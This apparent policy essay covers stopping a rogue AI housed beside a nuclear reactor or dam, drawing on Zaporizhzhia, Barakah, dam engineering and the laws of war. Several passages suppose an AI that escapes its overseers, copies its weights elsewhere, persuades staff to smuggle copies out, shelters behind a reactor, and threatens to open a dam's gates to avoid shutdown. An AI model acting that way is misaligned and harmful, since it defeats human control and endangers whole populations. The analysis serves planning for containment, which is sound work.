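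After a reactor shuts down, its decay heat falls quickly at first and then slowly. If a government expects to do something that could interrupt the plant's power supply, shutting the reactor down a week earlier would reduce the heat to about a quarter of its level one hour after shutdown. Staff would then have much more time to respond if something failed. But a week's notice might give the AI, or the people protecting it, time to move a copy elsewhere. Cutting the network before shutting down the reactor would reduce that risk.

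### Cutting the regional grid

Blacking out the region cuts off a nuclear plant's customers and its off-site power at the same time, because both depend on the same grid. Some reactors can reduce their output far enough to supply only their own equipment. Otherwise the reactor trips, and cooling depends on the diesel generators. Two independent lines protect a plant if one line fails, but not if the whole region has no electricity.

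If the diesels also fail, the plant is in a station blackout, which the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes as a complete loss of off-site and on-site alternating-current power with a turbine trip. Some newer designs cope without electricity. The NRC's review of one, by the company NuScale, found that its safety functions need neither off-site nor on-site power in the accidents it has to withstand. Most plants now running do need power, as outages at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine and Barakah in the United Arab Emirates have shown.

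Meanwhile, the AI may keep running. If the reactor stays on at low output, a direct line could still power part of the data centre. If the reactor trips, the data centre's batteries and generators take over. The AI could run for another day while hospitals and water pumps across the region are without power.

Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 measures for an imminent loss of human control over the future. He proposes authorising a response only if the damage from the AI roughly matches the damage the response would do. He expects a wide shutdown of infrastructure to disrupt medical, food and water supplies, perhaps for billions of people. Such a shutdown would also disrupt reactor cooling. For an AI in one known building, a regional blackout fails this test by a wide margin, because opening the building's own breakers would affect the AI at least as much and harm far fewer people.

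A government facing an AI spread over many sites might still consider blacking out the whole region. It could first shut down the region's reactors, check the diesel supply for their backup generators, and try to keep one live line to each plant. Grid operators usually plan to restore power to nuclear plants early after a blackout, and here they would need a way to do so without also restoring power to the data centre.

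### When a dam's turbines stop

Disconnection is easier to manage at hydroelectric dams. When a large customer is disconnected, the controls close the vanes that let water into the turbines to keep the turbines from spinning too fast. The controls close the vanes over several seconds because stopping a long column of water suddenly would send a damaging pressure surge back through the pipes.

The river keeps flowing into the reservoir, so the operators have to let the water past some other way, through bypass valves, outlets low in the dam, or spillways, which carry water over or around the dam. Some spillways have no gates, and water flows through them once it reaches their crest. Others have motor-driven gates, and dams normally have backup power for the motors.

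The smaller the reservoir, the faster the operators have to act. Suppose 500 cubic metres of water a second are passing through the turbines, then all the turbines stop and nothing else opens. A reservoir covering 50 square kilometres would rise by less than 4 centimetres an hour, but one covering a single square kilometre would rise by 1.8 metres an hour. Operators at a small reservoir would need to have the gates ready before anyone disconnected the data centre.

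People downstream also need a warning. The river falls when the turbines stop and rises again when the gates open, which can endanger anyone on the banks. But a dam has no equivalent of decay heat, and many hydroelectric stations can restart without power from the grid. Except during a flood, even a regional blackout should leave the dam itself safe.

### Cutting the network links

Telecoms companies can often disable a data centre's connections from equipment far outside the fence, which makes the measure useful at a held site. They can restore service later with little trouble. They would have to find every route, including satellite and mobile links, and leave working any line the power station uses to contact the grid operator or the emergency services.

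Of the six measures, this one probably disturbs a reactor least, because the data centre keeps drawing power. The load may still drop if the AI spends most of its time answering outside requests, since its machines have less to do when those requests stop. The station's control room should therefore expect a change in load even if nobody opens a breaker.

After the network is cut, the AI can still work with whatever is stored in the building and communicate with people there. It might persuade someone to carry a copy of it out of the building on a drive. Cutting the network is therefore better as a first step than as the only one. It stops the AI from copying itself over the network while engineers work out how to remove the power safely.

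### A cyber operation

A state with no access to the building, such as a foreign host or a wartime enemy, might try to stop the AI through its software. Some operations only suspend the AI's programs and can be reversed, while others delete the model or damage the machines.

The effect on the power station depends mostly on whether the operation stays inside the data centre. Marchetti and Groth include cyberattacks among the events that could cause load rejections and voltage disturbances at a coupled plant. They are concerned about digital controls that link the two sites. An attacker abroad would find it hard to know how separate the two sites' controls are, and could not warn the reactor's operators.

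The intrusion might also fail, because an AI that is good at finding software flaws might notice it and repair the damage. The attacker might not be able to tell whether the AI had stopped, whereas after opening a breaker, they could check the meter to see whether the building was still drawing power.

### Retaking the site

Police or soldiers can give engineers access to the machines. That allows a complete shutdown, including the backup generators, and lets investigators look for signs that the AI has copied itself. But it risks gunfire near a reactor, which could kill people or damage large electrical equipment, and repairs could take months.

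The reactor's operators matter as much as its equipment. In armed conflict, according to Zeith and Giorgou, whoever controls a nuclear plant must maintain its backup generators and make sure that staff can reach the plant and work there without coercion. If they cannot guarantee safe operation, they should shut the plant down partly or fully. Other precautions include warning systems, iodine tablets and evacuation plans. Police planning a peacetime raid would benefit from taking the same precautions.

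The police may not need to assault the site. If the occupiers hold only the data centre, the police can open its breakers, disable its network and cut off fuel to its generators while the plant runs normally. The AI should then stop within days. A siege works less well if the occupiers also hold the plant, because cutting off fuel to the reactor's diesel generators would endanger everyone nearby.

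In a war between parties to Protocol I, commandos sent to seize a data centre could not treat the reactor's guards as targets merely because they were armed. Schmitt's Lieber Institute article on dams explains that Article 56 protects guards whose only task is to defend the installation, provided that they act defensively and carry suitably limited weapons. Guards who opened fire to protect a military data centre would probably lose this protection. Article 15 of Protocol II, which covers civil wars, has no similar rule.

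### Copies elsewhere

Stopping the machines beside the reactor may not stop the AI. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which halts an incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before people restore what they switched off. If they restore the power without neutralisation, they face the same threat again.

Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that splits its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, among many people's home devices. A small program could monitor the news and reassemble the AI once the authorities relaxed. He admits that running a model this way might be extremely slow. Keeping a copy in an ordinary data centre would be simpler and seems more likely.

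Disconnecting an AI works best early. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable AI has broken free but still depends on machines that people can identify. Barnett and colleagues warn that controlling a model could become impossible once its weights have spread. One remedy they list is to make the model run only on particular hardware, so that a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere. By their assessment, this technology does not yet have a working prototype.

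Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from hostile behaviour. If several AI systems fall into a harmful loop by accident, a brief automatic cut-off may be enough, and operators can soon reset it. If an AI is working against its overseers, the restrictions have to stay until someone has verified that the threat is gone. This favours measures that a society can keep up for a long time. A power station can do without one customer for months if it can sell the electricity elsewhere, but a region cannot do without electricity for even a few weeks.

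A risky raid or a blackout is harder to justify if the AI is already running elsewhere, because stopping it at the reactor achieves less. Stopping it there is worth more if that is the only copy, but in that case cutting the network and the power will probably stop it.

### Which measures are attacks in law

In wartime, the proportionality rule, most precautions and Article 56 of Protocol I limit a measure only if it is an attack, which Article 49 defines as an act of violence against the adversary. The definition does not apply in peacetime, so a police raid is not an attack in this sense even if officers fire their weapons.

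Biggio and Kastelic (2026) explain in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* that, under the traditional test, an act is violent if it is expected to cause death, injury, damage or destruction. Blowing up an enemy's substation meets this test, and so does storming a building that enemy troops defend. A utility that opens a breaker at its own government's request commits no violence.

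States disagree about operations that disable a computer without damaging it. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, describes the range of views in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026). The narrowest view with public support requires expected physical harm. A slightly wider one also includes loss of function that requires replacing parts. Others include disabling a system in any way, and the widest view also includes corrupting or destroying data. Ukraine recently combined the two narrower views.

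Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that had mentioned the meaning of "attack" in published positions on cyber operations. Twelve favoured a wider reading, six favoured a narrower one, and the rest took no clear position. Most states have not addressed the question. The grouping also depends on how each state's position is interpreted. *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists Denmark, Israel and Peru under the narrow reading and includes France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand under the wide one. Biggio and Kastelic interpret New Zealand's statement more narrowly, as covering only a permanent loss of function.

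They also consider a case in which an army sends malware into the control system of a grid that supplies two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records. The operation counts as an attack under either view if the army should expect fires in the buildings, but only under the wider view if it should expect just deleted data and lost function.

States disagree about whether disabling a system without physically damaging it is an attack. Beside a reactor, this matters mainly for operations whose effects stay inside the data centre. Even Israel, which defines "attack" narrowly, accepts that a loss of function counts when it is expected to lead to physical damage. Its example is cutting the power to a military airfield so that an aircraft crashes. By the same reasoning, cutting a reactor's power would be an attack if the attacker should expect the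 fuel to overheat. Article 56 of Protocol I would then apply between parties to the protocol.

An operation that only switches off the data centre is harder to classify. It should not cause a release, so Article 56 would not forbid it even if it were an attack. An attack would still need a lawful target, and running a harmful AI that serves no army probably does not make the data centre one. A wartime enemy that disabled such an AI would therefore be attacking a civilian object under the wider definition of an attack, but the operation might be lawful under the narrower one. The narrower definition protects civilian computers less and leaves more room to stop a dangerous AI.

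Even the narrower view is not quite clear. Biggio and Kastelic first write that operations short of attack may be directed only against military objectives, but their worked case drops that limit and leaves the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, along with any special protections. If the limit applies, neither view would allow an enemy to disable a purely civilian AI.

Deleting the model raises a separate dispute about whether data is an "object". Biggio and Kastelic count 11 states with a published view: seven treat data as an object, two do not, and two want further study. In the view of those seven, erasing an AI's weights could count as destroying an object even if no hardware were destroyed. But treating data as an object can also favour a milder operation, because Article 57(3) requires an attacker to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several military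 objectives offer a similar advantage. Biggio and Kastelic suggest that this may mean attacking only the data.

A state that disconnects an AI on its own territory is normally not carrying out an attack, because under Article 49 an attack must be directed against an adversary. But Article 49(2) also covers attacks on a state's own territory while an enemy controls it, so a government that bombed its own occupied power station would be carrying out an attack.

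In wartime, according to Zeith and Giorgou, a government that still controls its plant must take all feasible measures to prevent a release and avoid any action that would risk one. It could break this duty without attacking anything, for example by blacking out its own region to stop an AI and leaving a reactor without reliable cooling.

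## What the wars in Ukraine and the Gulf show about captured and threatened reactors

Russian forces have held the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in south-eastern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, since March 2022. The fighting has cut it off from the grid 28 times, and each time diesel generators have had to power the pumps that cool its fuel. It is the only large nuclear power station that an army has captured and kept, so it is the best evidence of how a standoff at a reactor develops. No AI runs at the plant, so any lesson for a co-located data centre is an inference.

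### Zaporizhzhia under occupation

Before the war, the plant's six reactors supplied roughly 20% of Ukraine's electricity, according to the Kyiv Post. Russian troops took the site on March 4, 2022, after a gun battle that set fire to a training building a few hundred metres from the nearest reactor. Radiation levels did not rise. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* describes the invasion as the first armed conflict amid the facilities of a major nuclear power programme. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog.)

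Ukrainian staff kept running the Zaporizhzhia plant under Russian guard, and for six months it supplied Ukraine's grid. As shelling repeatedly cut the power lines, the operators shut the reactors down. The plant stopped generating on September 11, 2022, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ обсуждает с Россией и Украиной пополнение запасов дизтоплива на ЗАЭС* (2026). All six reactors are now in cold shutdown, with the water around the fuel well below boiling point.

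In October 2022, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree moving the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant to Russian jurisdiction under Rosatom. Energoatom, the Ukrainian company that ran it before, still claims ownership, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2023. Russia could not quickly replace the people who knew the reactors, so it pressured them to stay and change sides. Soldiers detained the plant's Ukrainian director at the end of September 2022 and expelled him a few days later. From February 2024, the Russian management refused entry to workers who had not signed contracts with the new operator. According to RBC-Ukraine, Putin has since said that Ukrainian specialists still work there and that all have received Russian passports.

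Russia and Ukraine dispute how many weapons Russia keeps at the plant. In May 2023, Ukraine's ambassador told the UN Security Council that about 500 soldiers and 50 heavy weapons were on the site, according to UN News' *IAEA chief outlines five principles to avert nuclear ‘catastrophe’ in Ukraine* (2023). Russia's ambassador replied that there had never been heavy weapons there, nor any troops who could attack from the plant. IAEA inspectors have been on site since September 2022, and their first report described Russian military vehicles in the turbine halls. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said after the Security Council meeting that his team saw no heavy military equipment at that time. But the inspectors do not have full access, and in November 2024 the plant again kept them out of the western parts of four turbine halls, Nuclear Engineering International reported. There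 is therefore good evidence that military vehicles have been at the plant, but Ukraine's figures remain unproven.

#### The loss of the Kakhovka reservoir

On June 6, 2023, an explosion breached the Kakhovka dam, on the Dnipro river downstream of the nuclear plant. Russian forces controlled the dam, and each side blamed the other. The flood drowned people in towns below the dam. The reservoir above it, which supplied the plant's cooling water, drained.

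The plant got through this because its reactors had not generated power for nine months and needed little water. It also had a separate cooling pond, and workers later drilled wells on the site. According to the IAEA's *Update 337*, groundwater now supplies the safety systems that cool the reactors and spent fuel, and in January 2026 inspectors checked that the wells would not freeze. Reactors at full power would need far more water than wells can provide.

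Kakhovka also shows that anyone planning to strike a data centre at a dam would have to consider any reactors upstream that draw on the reservoir, as well as towns downstream.

### Twenty-eight losses of outside power

Before the war, the Zaporizhzhia plant had ten high-voltage lines available, four at 750 kilovolts and six at 330, according to the IAEA. The last 750-kilovolt line, Dniprovska, has been out of service since March 24, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026). That left one 330-kilovolt line, Ferosplavna-1.

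With so few lines left, the plant lost all off-site power much more often. It had done so seven times by May 2023. The tenth loss ended in late October 2025, and 18 more followed over the next 13 months. Some were brief. The IAEA's *Update 348* reported that the plant was without off-site power for about an hour on April 26, 2026.

The outage at Zaporizhzhia that began on August 20, 2026, lasted 18 days. Military activity had delayed a diesel delivery expected in May, and by the end of August Grossi warned that the plant could face a station blackout within about ten days. The operators said they had enough fuel but could not bring in more because of shelling on the access roads, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026). IAEA staff watched trucks move several dozen tonnes of diesel to the plant from two nearby stores. During the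 outage, a drone incident near the cooling pond injured two workers.

The line failed again on November 8, as The Moscow Times' *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant Relying on Generators Again After Losing Internal Power Supply* (2026) reported. Ten days later, Grossi told the IAEA's governing board that long outages had depleted the diesel stocks and that he was discussing with both governments how to refill them.

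#### What the diesel allows

The 28th loss of off-site power at Zaporizhzhia began at 05:28 on November 25, 2026. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) describes how the staff conserved generator fuel. Four of the plant's 19 emergency generators started automatically, and the staff later shut down two. They turned off the site's heating despite the cold. They also stopped all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors and ran only the spent-fuel cooling pumps at two units. The water slowly warmed, so they planned to restart pumps periodically to keep temperatures within safe limits.

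The IAEA estimated that the fuel would last more than ten days with two generators running. Running all four would have roughly halved that time, if each burns fuel at a similar rate. The outage lasted about ten and a half days, so the margin could have been thin without new supplies. On December 1, the plant told the IAEA that it had received 100 tonnes of diesel. According to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026), this was the first delivery since March, although Rosatom had announced extra supplies in September.

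These savings were possible only because the fuel had been cooling for more than four years and produced little decay heat.

A 100-tonne delivery of the same diesel would power a 300-megawatt data centre like the campus at Susquehanna for less than two hours, because a large generator burns around 0.2 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, or 60 tonnes an hour at that load. But a single rack of AI chips drawing 100 kilowatts would use only about 20 kilograms an hour, so the same delivery could run it for nearly seven months. One rack may be enough to run a copy of a large model. If the people holding a data centre switched off nearly everything else, cutting off their fuel could therefore take months to stop the AI.

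### How the local ceasefires work

Both sides of the Dnipro have to be safe before anyone can repair the plant's power lines. The plant is on the Russian-held south bank, but the damage in August and November 2026 was on the north side, where Ukrainian engineers do the repairs. Since autumn 2025, the IAEA has arranged local ceasefires to let them work.

The IAEA begins by proposing a small ceasefire zone to both governments. *Update 336* reports that in January 2026, after fighting damaged a backup line, the agency asked for a ceasefire about 10 kilometres from the switchyard of a neighbouring coal- and gas-fired power station. Once both sides had agreed to the truce, the fourth of its kind, IAEA observers travelled from Vienna to the front line to watch the repairs.

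In September, during the seventh truce, crews cleared mines and Ukrainian technicians then spent three days repairing the line. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) reports that Energoatom afterwards put the plant's electricity use at 11 megawatts. The plant, which has an operating capacity of 5,700 megawatts, was at risk because it lacked about 0.2% of that amount.

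The IAEA was already working on the ninth truce on November 26, nine days before it began. Rosatom publicly proposed a start date of December 5, according to *Russia proposes local ceasefire to repair power line at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (Ali, 2026). The shooting stopped at 6 a.m. that day. Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, said Russian operators were working with Ukrainian specialists to restore the supply. The plant's Russian management said grid power returned the same evening, according to New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026).

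These agreements covered only particular repairs, and neither side had to accept the other's claim to the plant. A few days' pause in fighting near one pylon was much easier to agree on than a demilitarised zone around Zaporizhzhia. World Nuclear News' *Grossi says Zaporizhzhia principles 'step in right direction'* reported that Grossi had earlier spent months trying to negotiate such a zone, but that the two sides could not agree on the details. Russia blamed Ukraine for the failure, while Ukraine insisted that Russian troops leave altogether.

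### Chernobyl, Barakah and Bushehr

Russian troops also occupied Chernobyl, from the first day of the invasion until March 31, 2022. Its last working reactor had closed in 2000, but the site still stores spent fuel. The troops kept the workers then on shift from going home for more than three weeks. In March, the site lost its grid connection for several days and depended on diesel generators. Staff exhaustion was arguably a greater danger than the loss of power, since the IAEA judged that the old fuel produced so little heat that the water in its storage pool could keep it cool without electricity.

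On May 17, 2026, a drone struck an electrical generator outside the inner security perimeter of the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates. The fire disrupted off-site power to Unit 3, an operating reactor, which needed its emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours. Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal. The UAE said the drone came from Iraq, but nobody has independently established who was responsible, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026).

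Barakah may be the first case in which a strike on an operating nuclear plant's own site caused a loss of off-site power. The Arms Control Association calls it the first known case of an operating commercial reactor losing off-site power because of any military attack. That seems too strong, because Russian strikes on the grid did this to Ukrainian plants with running reactors in November 2022, and Grossi told the Security Council in May 2023 that all of Ukraine's nuclear plants had lost off-site power at some point in the war.

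Either way, a co-located data centre would probably stand in the same outer area as that generator, so a weapon that missed the data centre could cause the same kind of damage.

Grossi told the Security Council that a direct hit on Barakah could release a very large amount of radioactivity, and that disabling its power lines could make a meltdown more likely. In the worst cases, people anywhere from a few to several hundred kilometres away might have to evacuate, shelter or take iodine tablets, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi warns at Security Council against attacks on nuclear plants*. He was not predicting the effects of a single small drone. On May 26, the Council condemned the strike as a flagrant violation of international law.

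World Nuclear News also mentions an IAEA report of a projectile incident 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran, in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran. There is no sign that it caused a radioactive release. Muthukumar, writing in Völkerrechtsblog, treats the reports with some caution but argues that repeated military operations around a working reactor reduce its margin of safety even when they damage nothing. An attacker aiming at a data centre 350 metres from a reactor would be deliberately accepting a similar risk.

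### The IAEA's pillars and principles

In March 2022, the IAEA set out seven conditions, called the Seven Indispensable Pillars, for keeping a nuclear site safe during a war. They are general enough to apply to a police operation as well. The right-hand column of the table applies them to AI, which the agency has not done.

| What the IAEA says a nuclear site needs | What that would mean when stopping an AI next door |
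|---|---|
| Physically intact reactors, fuel pools and waste stores | No explosions or large fires near them |
| Safety and security equipment that always works | Checking what each breaker and cable also supplies |
| Staff who can do their jobs and decide without undue pressure | Warning the control room and keeping gunmen out of it |
| Secure off-site power | No regional blackout |
| Uninterrupted supplies and transport | Letting the plant's diesel through a siege |
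| Radiation monitoring and emergency preparations | Sparing the monitoring links when cutting the network |
| Reliable communication with the regulator | Keeping the plant's own phone and data lines open |

Grossi told the IAEA's board that six of the seven safety pillars at Zaporizhzhia were compromised, according to United24 Media's *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant in Peril as IAEA Finds Six Safety Pillars Compromised*.

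On May 30, 2023, Grossi presented five more specific principles for Zaporizhzhia to the Security Council. The IAEA lists them as follows, in slightly shortened form:

- Nobody should attack the plant or launch an attack from it, and in particular nobody should target the reactors, spent fuel, other critical infrastructure or staff.
- Nobody should use the plant to store or base heavy weapons, or soldiers who could attack from it.
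- Nobody should put its off-site power at risk, and all efforts should go into keeping that power available and secure.
- Everything essential to its safe and secure operation should have protection from attack and sabotage.
- Nobody should do anything that undermines these principles.

The principles do not clearly cover a military AI. The second concerns heavy weapons and soldiers, so an army could install computers at the plant without breaking its literal terms. If those computers guided drones in battle, Ukraine could argue that Russia was breaking the first principle by attacking from the plant. Russia would presumably answer that the drones had taken off somewhere else. The third principle is more useful because it plainly rules out cutting the plant's only power line to stop an AI, whatever the AI is doing.

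Grossi called the principles a bare minimum. According to VCDNP's *Nuclear Sites at Risk and the IAEA’s Seven Pillars*, Ambassador Benno Laggner told a seminar in Vienna that the principles and the pillars were a sensible approach for other conflicts too.

#### What the IAEA cannot do

Neither the pillars nor the principles come with a means of enforcement. Grossi said in 2023 that the IAEA has "one single power – the power of the pen", meaning it can report what it sees and hope that publicity deters attacks. Muthukumar likewise writes that the agency can monitor, assess, warn and assist, but cannot demilitarise a site or enforce a protected zone while fighting continues.

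Even the IAEA's reporting depends on the occupier. In November 2024, Russia's foreign ministry said that IAEA experts were at Zaporizhzhia only with Russia's consent, and only for as long as Russia considered their presence justified. That month, the plant's management refused to let them visit its diesel store, citing security. The experts therefore could not check for themselves how much fuel was there, which determines how long the plant can go without grid power.

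IAEA inspectors gave both sides information that neither would have trusted from the other. At a data centre beside a reactor, similar observers could confirm that the plant had working generators before police cut the AI's power. Other experts would have to check whether the AI had stopped, since IAEA staff specialize in reactors rather than AI models.

Muthukumar also suggests agreeing in advance on templates for safety zones and procedures for notification and rapid technical assessment. The Zaporizhzhia truces support this idea, because negotiators took more than a week to arrange the ninth truce while the plant was burning its diesel.

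### What carries over to a misbehaving AI

Whoever captures a reactor benefits from the other side's fear of an accident. A Ukrainian military spokesman said Ukraine had held back around Zaporizhzhia while Russian forces used the plant for attacks, according to razomua.media's *Ceasefire near the Zaporizhzhia NPP*. Russia denies attacking from the plant and accuses Ukraine of shelling it. Even if that denial is true, Russian troops there have been safer than they would be in an ordinary factory, because Ukraine cannot bomb them without endangering its own population. People guarding an AI beside a working reactor would gain the same protection without bringing in heavy weapons. The protection is incomplete, as the repeated drone incidents at Zaporizhzhia show.

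The plants' most persistent weakness has been their reliance on outside power. At both Zaporizhzhia and Barakah, the reactors survived nearby attacks, but staff had to switch to diesel generators. If a data centre and a plant depend on a single line, as Zaporizhzhia did for much of 2026, police who disconnect it to shut down the data centre would also leave the reactor on its generators.

Repairs could then require the occupiers' cooperation. At Zaporizhzhia, the engineers who could reach the broken line worked for one side, and the people who controlled the plant's switchyard worked for the other. At an occupied site with an AI, the authorities might repair a damaged line outside the fence and still need the occupiers to reconnect it. The occupiers could demand power for the AI in return, and negotiators would have to decide how much computing to allow in order to keep the reactor cooled.

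The occupation of Zaporizhzhia has lasted four years and nine months, and the truces have not brought its end any closer. This is a discouraging precedent for cases where a foreign host or wartime enemy controls the site, because a state with an army, a secure supply route and a Security Council veto can hold a nuclear plant for years. The precedent is weaker for a site seized by a few dozen armed people and surrounded by police, because the group would soon need food, fuel and relief for the control-room staff.

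### Where the comparison breaks down

#### A reactor that has to keep running

Zaporizhzhia has generated no electricity since 2022, but a reactor that directly supplies an AI has to keep running. That makes an accident more dangerous, but it also makes the reactor harder for a captor to use, because the captor would need fresh fuel every year or two, plenty of cooling water, trained operators and a stable grid.

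Ukraine's other nuclear plants show how difficult that is in wartime. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian nuclear plants forced to reduce reactor output due to Russian attacks* reports that Russian airstrikes on the power system in December 2025 forced several units to reduce output or disconnect. In a later incident, the loss of lines to neighbouring countries set off a cascade of failures inside Ukraine, and one reactor shut down automatically, according to the IAEA's *Update 339*. In both cases the fighting interrupted generation without a strike on a reactor. An AI that depended on such a plant could lose its main supply at any time.

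The AI might not need a running reactor, however. A data centre at a closed plant could draw its electricity from the line that powers the fuel's cooling pumps. The captor would then have most of the protection of a nuclear site without having to run a reactor. The overseers would also find it harder to cut off the AI safely, since the obvious way is to disconnect that line, which would stop the pumps.

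In December 2025, Putin said that the United States was interested in mining cryptocurrency at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant and in managing the plant jointly with Russia, without Ukraine (Hlushchenko, 2025, *Putin claims US is interested in joint management of Zaporizhzhia*). This is Putin's account of private talks, and cryptocurrency mining is not AI, but his statement shows that a government holding a captured reactor has considered using it for computing.

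Rosatom also has a plan to restart the reactors in stages once the military danger falls, according to Vedomosti's *«Росатом» подготовил план запуска энергоблоков ЗАЭС* (2026). The IAEA says no reactor should restart while the plant's safety and security remain in jeopardy. A restart would make Zaporizhzhia more like the AI case. The fuel would be hot again, so the plant's record so far of avoiding a release would be a poorer guide to the risk of one.

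#### Who wants the power back

The truces also work because neither government gains much from a blackout at the plant. Ukraine wants Zaporizhzhia back undamaged, and Russia wants to keep it. Restoring 11 megawatts to the plant's pumps gives neither side a military advantage.

An AI powered by the same line would change this. Its overseers would want power restored to the pumps but not to the AI, while its protectors would want it restored to both. If engineers could not separate the two supplies, every repair would also help the AI, and the overseers would have a reason to delay it. If engineers could separate them, a truce might look much like those on the Dnipro, with power restored to the plant, the data centre kept disconnected and observers checking the breakers.

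#### Bargaining with the captor

The people holding Zaporizhzhia have strong reasons to avoid a radioactive release. Russian soldiers and plant workers would be among the first exposed, and the contamination could reach Russia. The Russian government can also agree to truces that its troops will usually keep for the few days a repair takes. Nine such truces are good evidence that these bargains are possible even in a bitter war.

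An AI might depend on the plant even though radiation would not make it ill. A release that drove away the staff would leave nobody to maintain its machines or refuel its generators, so an AI that wanted to keep running there would have a reason to keep the reactor safe. That reason would be weaker if the AI had a copy elsewhere. Its overseers would be negotiating with it because it had stopped following instructions, so they would also find it hard to judge whether it would keep a promise.

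The authorities may do better to negotiate with the people on the site. Even an AI that directs its own defence needs human operators in the control room, at least with today's plants, and probably guards and technicians too. These people can get radiation sickness, they have families nearby, and the authorities can offer them safe passage or immunity from prosecution. If enough of them leave after shutting the reactor down safely, police can keep its cooling running while engineers disconnect the AI.

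## Using a hazard as a shield, and the argument from extreme danger

People who want to protect an AI could run it beside a reactor or dam to gain the kind of safety that Russian troops have at Zaporizhzhia. The laws of armed conflict forbid one version of this, called shielding, but even when one side breaks that rule, the other must still consider the people whom a release of radiation or water would harm. Some governments may argue that a sufficiently dangerous AI justifies a strike despite that harm.

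### What counts as shielding

In *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts*, Bouchié de Belle (2008) defines a human shield as a civilian placed in front of a military objective so that the enemy will hesitate to attack it. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq held foreign hostages near dams, oil refineries and steel mills. Article 51(7) of Protocol I forbids parties to a conflict from using the presence or movements of civilians in this way, and customary law extends the ban to civil wars.

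The ban on human shields covers bringing civilians to a target, which *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* calls "active" shielding, and bringing a target to civilians, which it calls "passive" shielding. An army that put a military AI beside a reactor to deter bombing would arguably be engaged in passive shielding, because the reactor deters an attack only because of the people it could harm, even if they live 30 kilometres away. No court seems to have applied the ban to a hazard of this kind.

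If a company builds beside a power station for its cheap, steady electricity, nobody has broken the ban, even though an attacker faces the same danger. Bouchié de Belle explains that the essential element is the intention to shield. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime also requires that someone moved civilians or took advantage of where they were. An army could therefore break the ban without building anything, for example by moving its targeting AI into an existing data centre because enemy bombers avoided the reactor next door.

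Deliberate siting is hard to prove, since an army can usually say that it wanted the electricity. A court may infer intention from the circumstances, such as a refusal to use an equally good site elsewhere. If it can't, two weaker duties still apply. Article 56(5) requires states to "endeavour to avoid" placing military objectives near dams and nuclear power stations, and Article 58 requires them to keep such objectives away from densely populated areas as far as feasible. None of these rules covers an AI that serves no army. Even if its owners chose a site at a dam to keep bombers away, they are not shielding a military objective unless the data centre is one.

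An AI might also exploit the hazard by copying itself to machines beside a reactor because it predicted that nobody would bomb them, or by gaining access to a dam's gates and threatening to open them if anyone cut its power. Article 51(7) binds the parties to a conflict, and an AI is unlikely to be one, so the legal duties fall on people. A commander who noticed that a military AI had moved itself to a protected site, and left it there because the site was protected, could be responsible for shielding. An owner who was trying to shut the AI down would lack the intention to shield it.

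An AI that threatens to cause a release is a worse problem for overseers than one that is merely located at a hazardous site, because even a mild measure against it could prompt it to carry out the threat. Before cutting the AI's power, engineers would have to remove its control over the dam's gates or the reactor, if necessary by switching them to manual operation.

### The attacker's duties stay in force

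Under Article 51(8), a violation by one side does not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. People living near a reactor count fully under the proportionality rule, no matter who put the AI there or why.

Volunteers are a harder case, such as supporters of the AI who camp beside the data centre to prevent an air strike. In 2006 Israel's High Court held that people who freely shield a terrorist organisation out of support for it take a direct part in hostilities, and they would therefore lose their protection. Bouchié de Belle instead asks whether the volunteers physically obstruct the attack. By her test, a crowd that blocks infantry might be taking a direct part, but people near the target of an air strike are only a legal obstacle, so the campers would keep their protection as civilians.

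Montazzoli, a US Army lawyer, objects in *Damned If You Do* (2022) that Article 56 encourages armies to put troops and equipment near dams by protecting them there. The concern about incentives has merit, but withdrawing the protection would mainly harm people downstream, who did not choose the site. It would also leave some of the incentive in place, because the ordinary proportionality rule also makes a strike unlawful if the expected flood is large enough.

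An attacker can sometimes get around a shield by choosing a different weapon. In an article on customary law for the Lieber Institute, Schmitt quotes an example from the Vietnam War. North Vietnam put anti-aircraft guns and missiles on earthen dikes and dams around Hanoi and Haiphong. American authorities judged that attacking them with ordinary bombs would be disproportionate, because the bombs would also have destroyed the dams and probably killed several hundred thousand civilians. President Nixon eventually approved strikes with antipersonnel bombs only, because these could disable the positions without badly damaging the dikes. Computers are also easy to damage, so an attacker who can reach them rarely needs a weapon that could break a dam.

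### The Tabqa Dam

The closest precedent for sheltering something valuable behind a hazard is the Tabqa Dam, on the Euphrates in Syria. Gulf News' *Syria's Tabqa Dam* gives its length as 4.5 kilometres, its height as 60 metres and its reservoir's capacity as 12 billion cubic metres. Islamic State controlled the dam until 2017. Raqqa, the group's main stronghold in Syria, is about 40 kilometres downstream.

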